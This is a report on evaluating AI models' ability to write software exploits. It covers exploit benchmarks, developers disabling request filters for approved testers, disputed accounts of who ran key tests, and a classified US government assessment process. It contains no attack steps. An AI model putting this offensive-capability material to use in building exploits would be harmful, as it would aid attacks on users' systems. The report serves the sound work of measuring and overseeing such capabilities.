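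Benchmarks also become less useful as agents get better at them. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his firm's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human help, and that by late 2025 those benchmarks were "useless". He meant tests older than ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench less than four months after the benchmark's release.

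A team using a public benchmark may still need an expert to notice when it is wrong. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro often couldn't establish which source files contained the flaw a proof of concept had triggered, which capped models' scores. OpenAI added an AI agent that reads the attempt and checks whether repairing those files stops the proof of concept from working, and it suggested the change to the maintainer. A team that ran the benchmark as downloaded would have reported the lower scores without knowing why.

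### Access from model and device makers

Most outsiders can't measure what a strong model can do unless its developer turns off some safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI did this for Wang and colleagues through their access programmes. Lee and Brumley tested Mythos Preview under a separate collaboration agreement with Anthropic.

The programmes remove filters that block requests, but not the model's trained tendency to refuse. Wang and colleagues counted 36 refusals from GPT-5.4 in ExploitGym even with the filters off. The model solved about 6% of tasks, so those refusals probably prevented only about two successes. Refusals could prevent many more successes for a model with stronger safety training, and a tester would have to separate them from tasks the model tried and failed.

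The developer also keeps control of the test. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models for ExploitBench and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Yet Lee and Brumley write in their paper that they ran all the experiments themselves and that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements, so the accounts conflict on who ran the most important model in the study.

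There is a similar disagreement about ExploitGym. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview received adjusted instructions in an additional file, while Cheng and colleagues write that every model had the same prompt. The extra instructions may have made little difference, but outsiders can't repeat the run to check without access to the model.

OpenAI has been similarly selective with Astra. In August it planned to let government agencies and chosen AI safety organisations test the model, and promised outside testers a set of recommended security controls. At release, a small group of testers got access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, and defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This caution is reasonable, since a criminal could use the same access to write exploits, but it also means that OpenAI decides who may check its own results.

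Device makers control access differently. Apple, for example, lends research iPhones only to approved people. A browser maker can also apply its own expertise to a developer's model. After Anthropic reported a first set of flaws in Firefox in February 2026, Mozilla's engineers built software that lets Claude models write test cases and run them against the browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that they built it on their existing infrastructure for fuzzing, the method ClusterFuzz uses to find bugs. The engineers could confirm and fix the flaws the model found, which few outside testers can do. But they aimed to repair Firefox, and the number of flaws repaired doesn't show how often a model could take over somebody's computer.

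### The US government's classified benchmark

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order from 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. They must also set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

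Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the order calls for developers of such models to give the government and selected companies 30 days of access before release. This early access is voluntary, but developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. If a developer refused early access, the NSA would presumably have to test the public version with its safeguards on, and would learn less.

The deadline was 1 August. On 12 August, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House had introduced the framework but had not disclosed how agencies would evaluate models or announced any agreements with developers. So outsiders couldn't tell whether the benchmark included complete browsers or phones, or whether any model had been tested on it.

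Keeping the benchmark secret has some advantages. A developer can't train on tasks it has never seen, and the agencies could use unreported vulnerabilities. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it probably employs more exploit specialists than any university. But if the benchmark stays classified, the NSA's specialists can't help anyone else build better targets, and outside researchers can't find mistakes in it.

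The public may lose another source of results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asks the White House about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings. The letter doesn't establish that the reports were true. If they were, the government could be testing more models while outsiders learned less about them.

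### Whether expertise is the main limit

AI models have already taken over some of the specialists' work, so the shortage of specialists may hold these tests back less than it seems. For ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write triggering inputs for vulnerabilities in ordinary programs where nobody had published one. People then checked that each input matched the description of the flaw.

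Newer models can probably do more. In a benchmark of 262 compiled programs without source code, OpenAI found that Astra fully worked out 99.2% with four attempts at each, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Studying closed software is a large part of preparing a phone or Windows target, so a tester with access to Astra may need fewer people for that work.

People can also learn the work faster than its reputation suggests. Calif had three part-time staff on its browser project, and the one who found all the vulnerabilities had almost no experience with browsers. They finished the exploits for the page process within two weeks of finding the flaws, and had a full chain on Windows by early May 2026. Making the chain reliable took a couple more weeks of occasional work. This is the firm's own account, and a talented newcomer with good colleagues might have managed it without AI. Still, the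 project suggests that testers can recruit beyond the few people with long experience in browsers.

Specialists have already done the difficult work for engine and Linux targets, and anyone can download the results, so expertise is probably no longer the main limit. A university that wants to run Astra on those targets is more likely to lack permission to use the model without its safeguards, or the tens of thousands of dollars that the runs cost.

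Packaged environments for complete browsers and phones are much rarer, and the limits of AI help matter more there. A model can prove that a task is possible by solving it, but it can't do this for tasks beyond its ability, which testers need to measure the next model. If testers keep only the flaws that today's models can trigger, they also risk filling the benchmark with flaws that suit models. Wang and colleagues may have done this to a small extent when they used Opus 4.6 to write missing inputs.

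Models also work best when there is a quick way to check their answers. Mozilla's early experiments with AI produced too many false reports to be practical at scale, and only became useful when the model could test whether each suspected bug was real. No such test exists for whether a target is realistic, which is why experts had to notice what OpenAI's first browser build lacked.

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models like Mythos Preview would become widely available in six to 12 months, and that exploit development would then need far less specialist knowledge. If they are right, many more people will be able to write exploits, but testers will still need someone who knows the deployed system well enough to question a result. A team with only one such person should have them inspect the target before the first run and read the failed attempts afterwards, and should leave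 the container scripts to somebody else or to a model.
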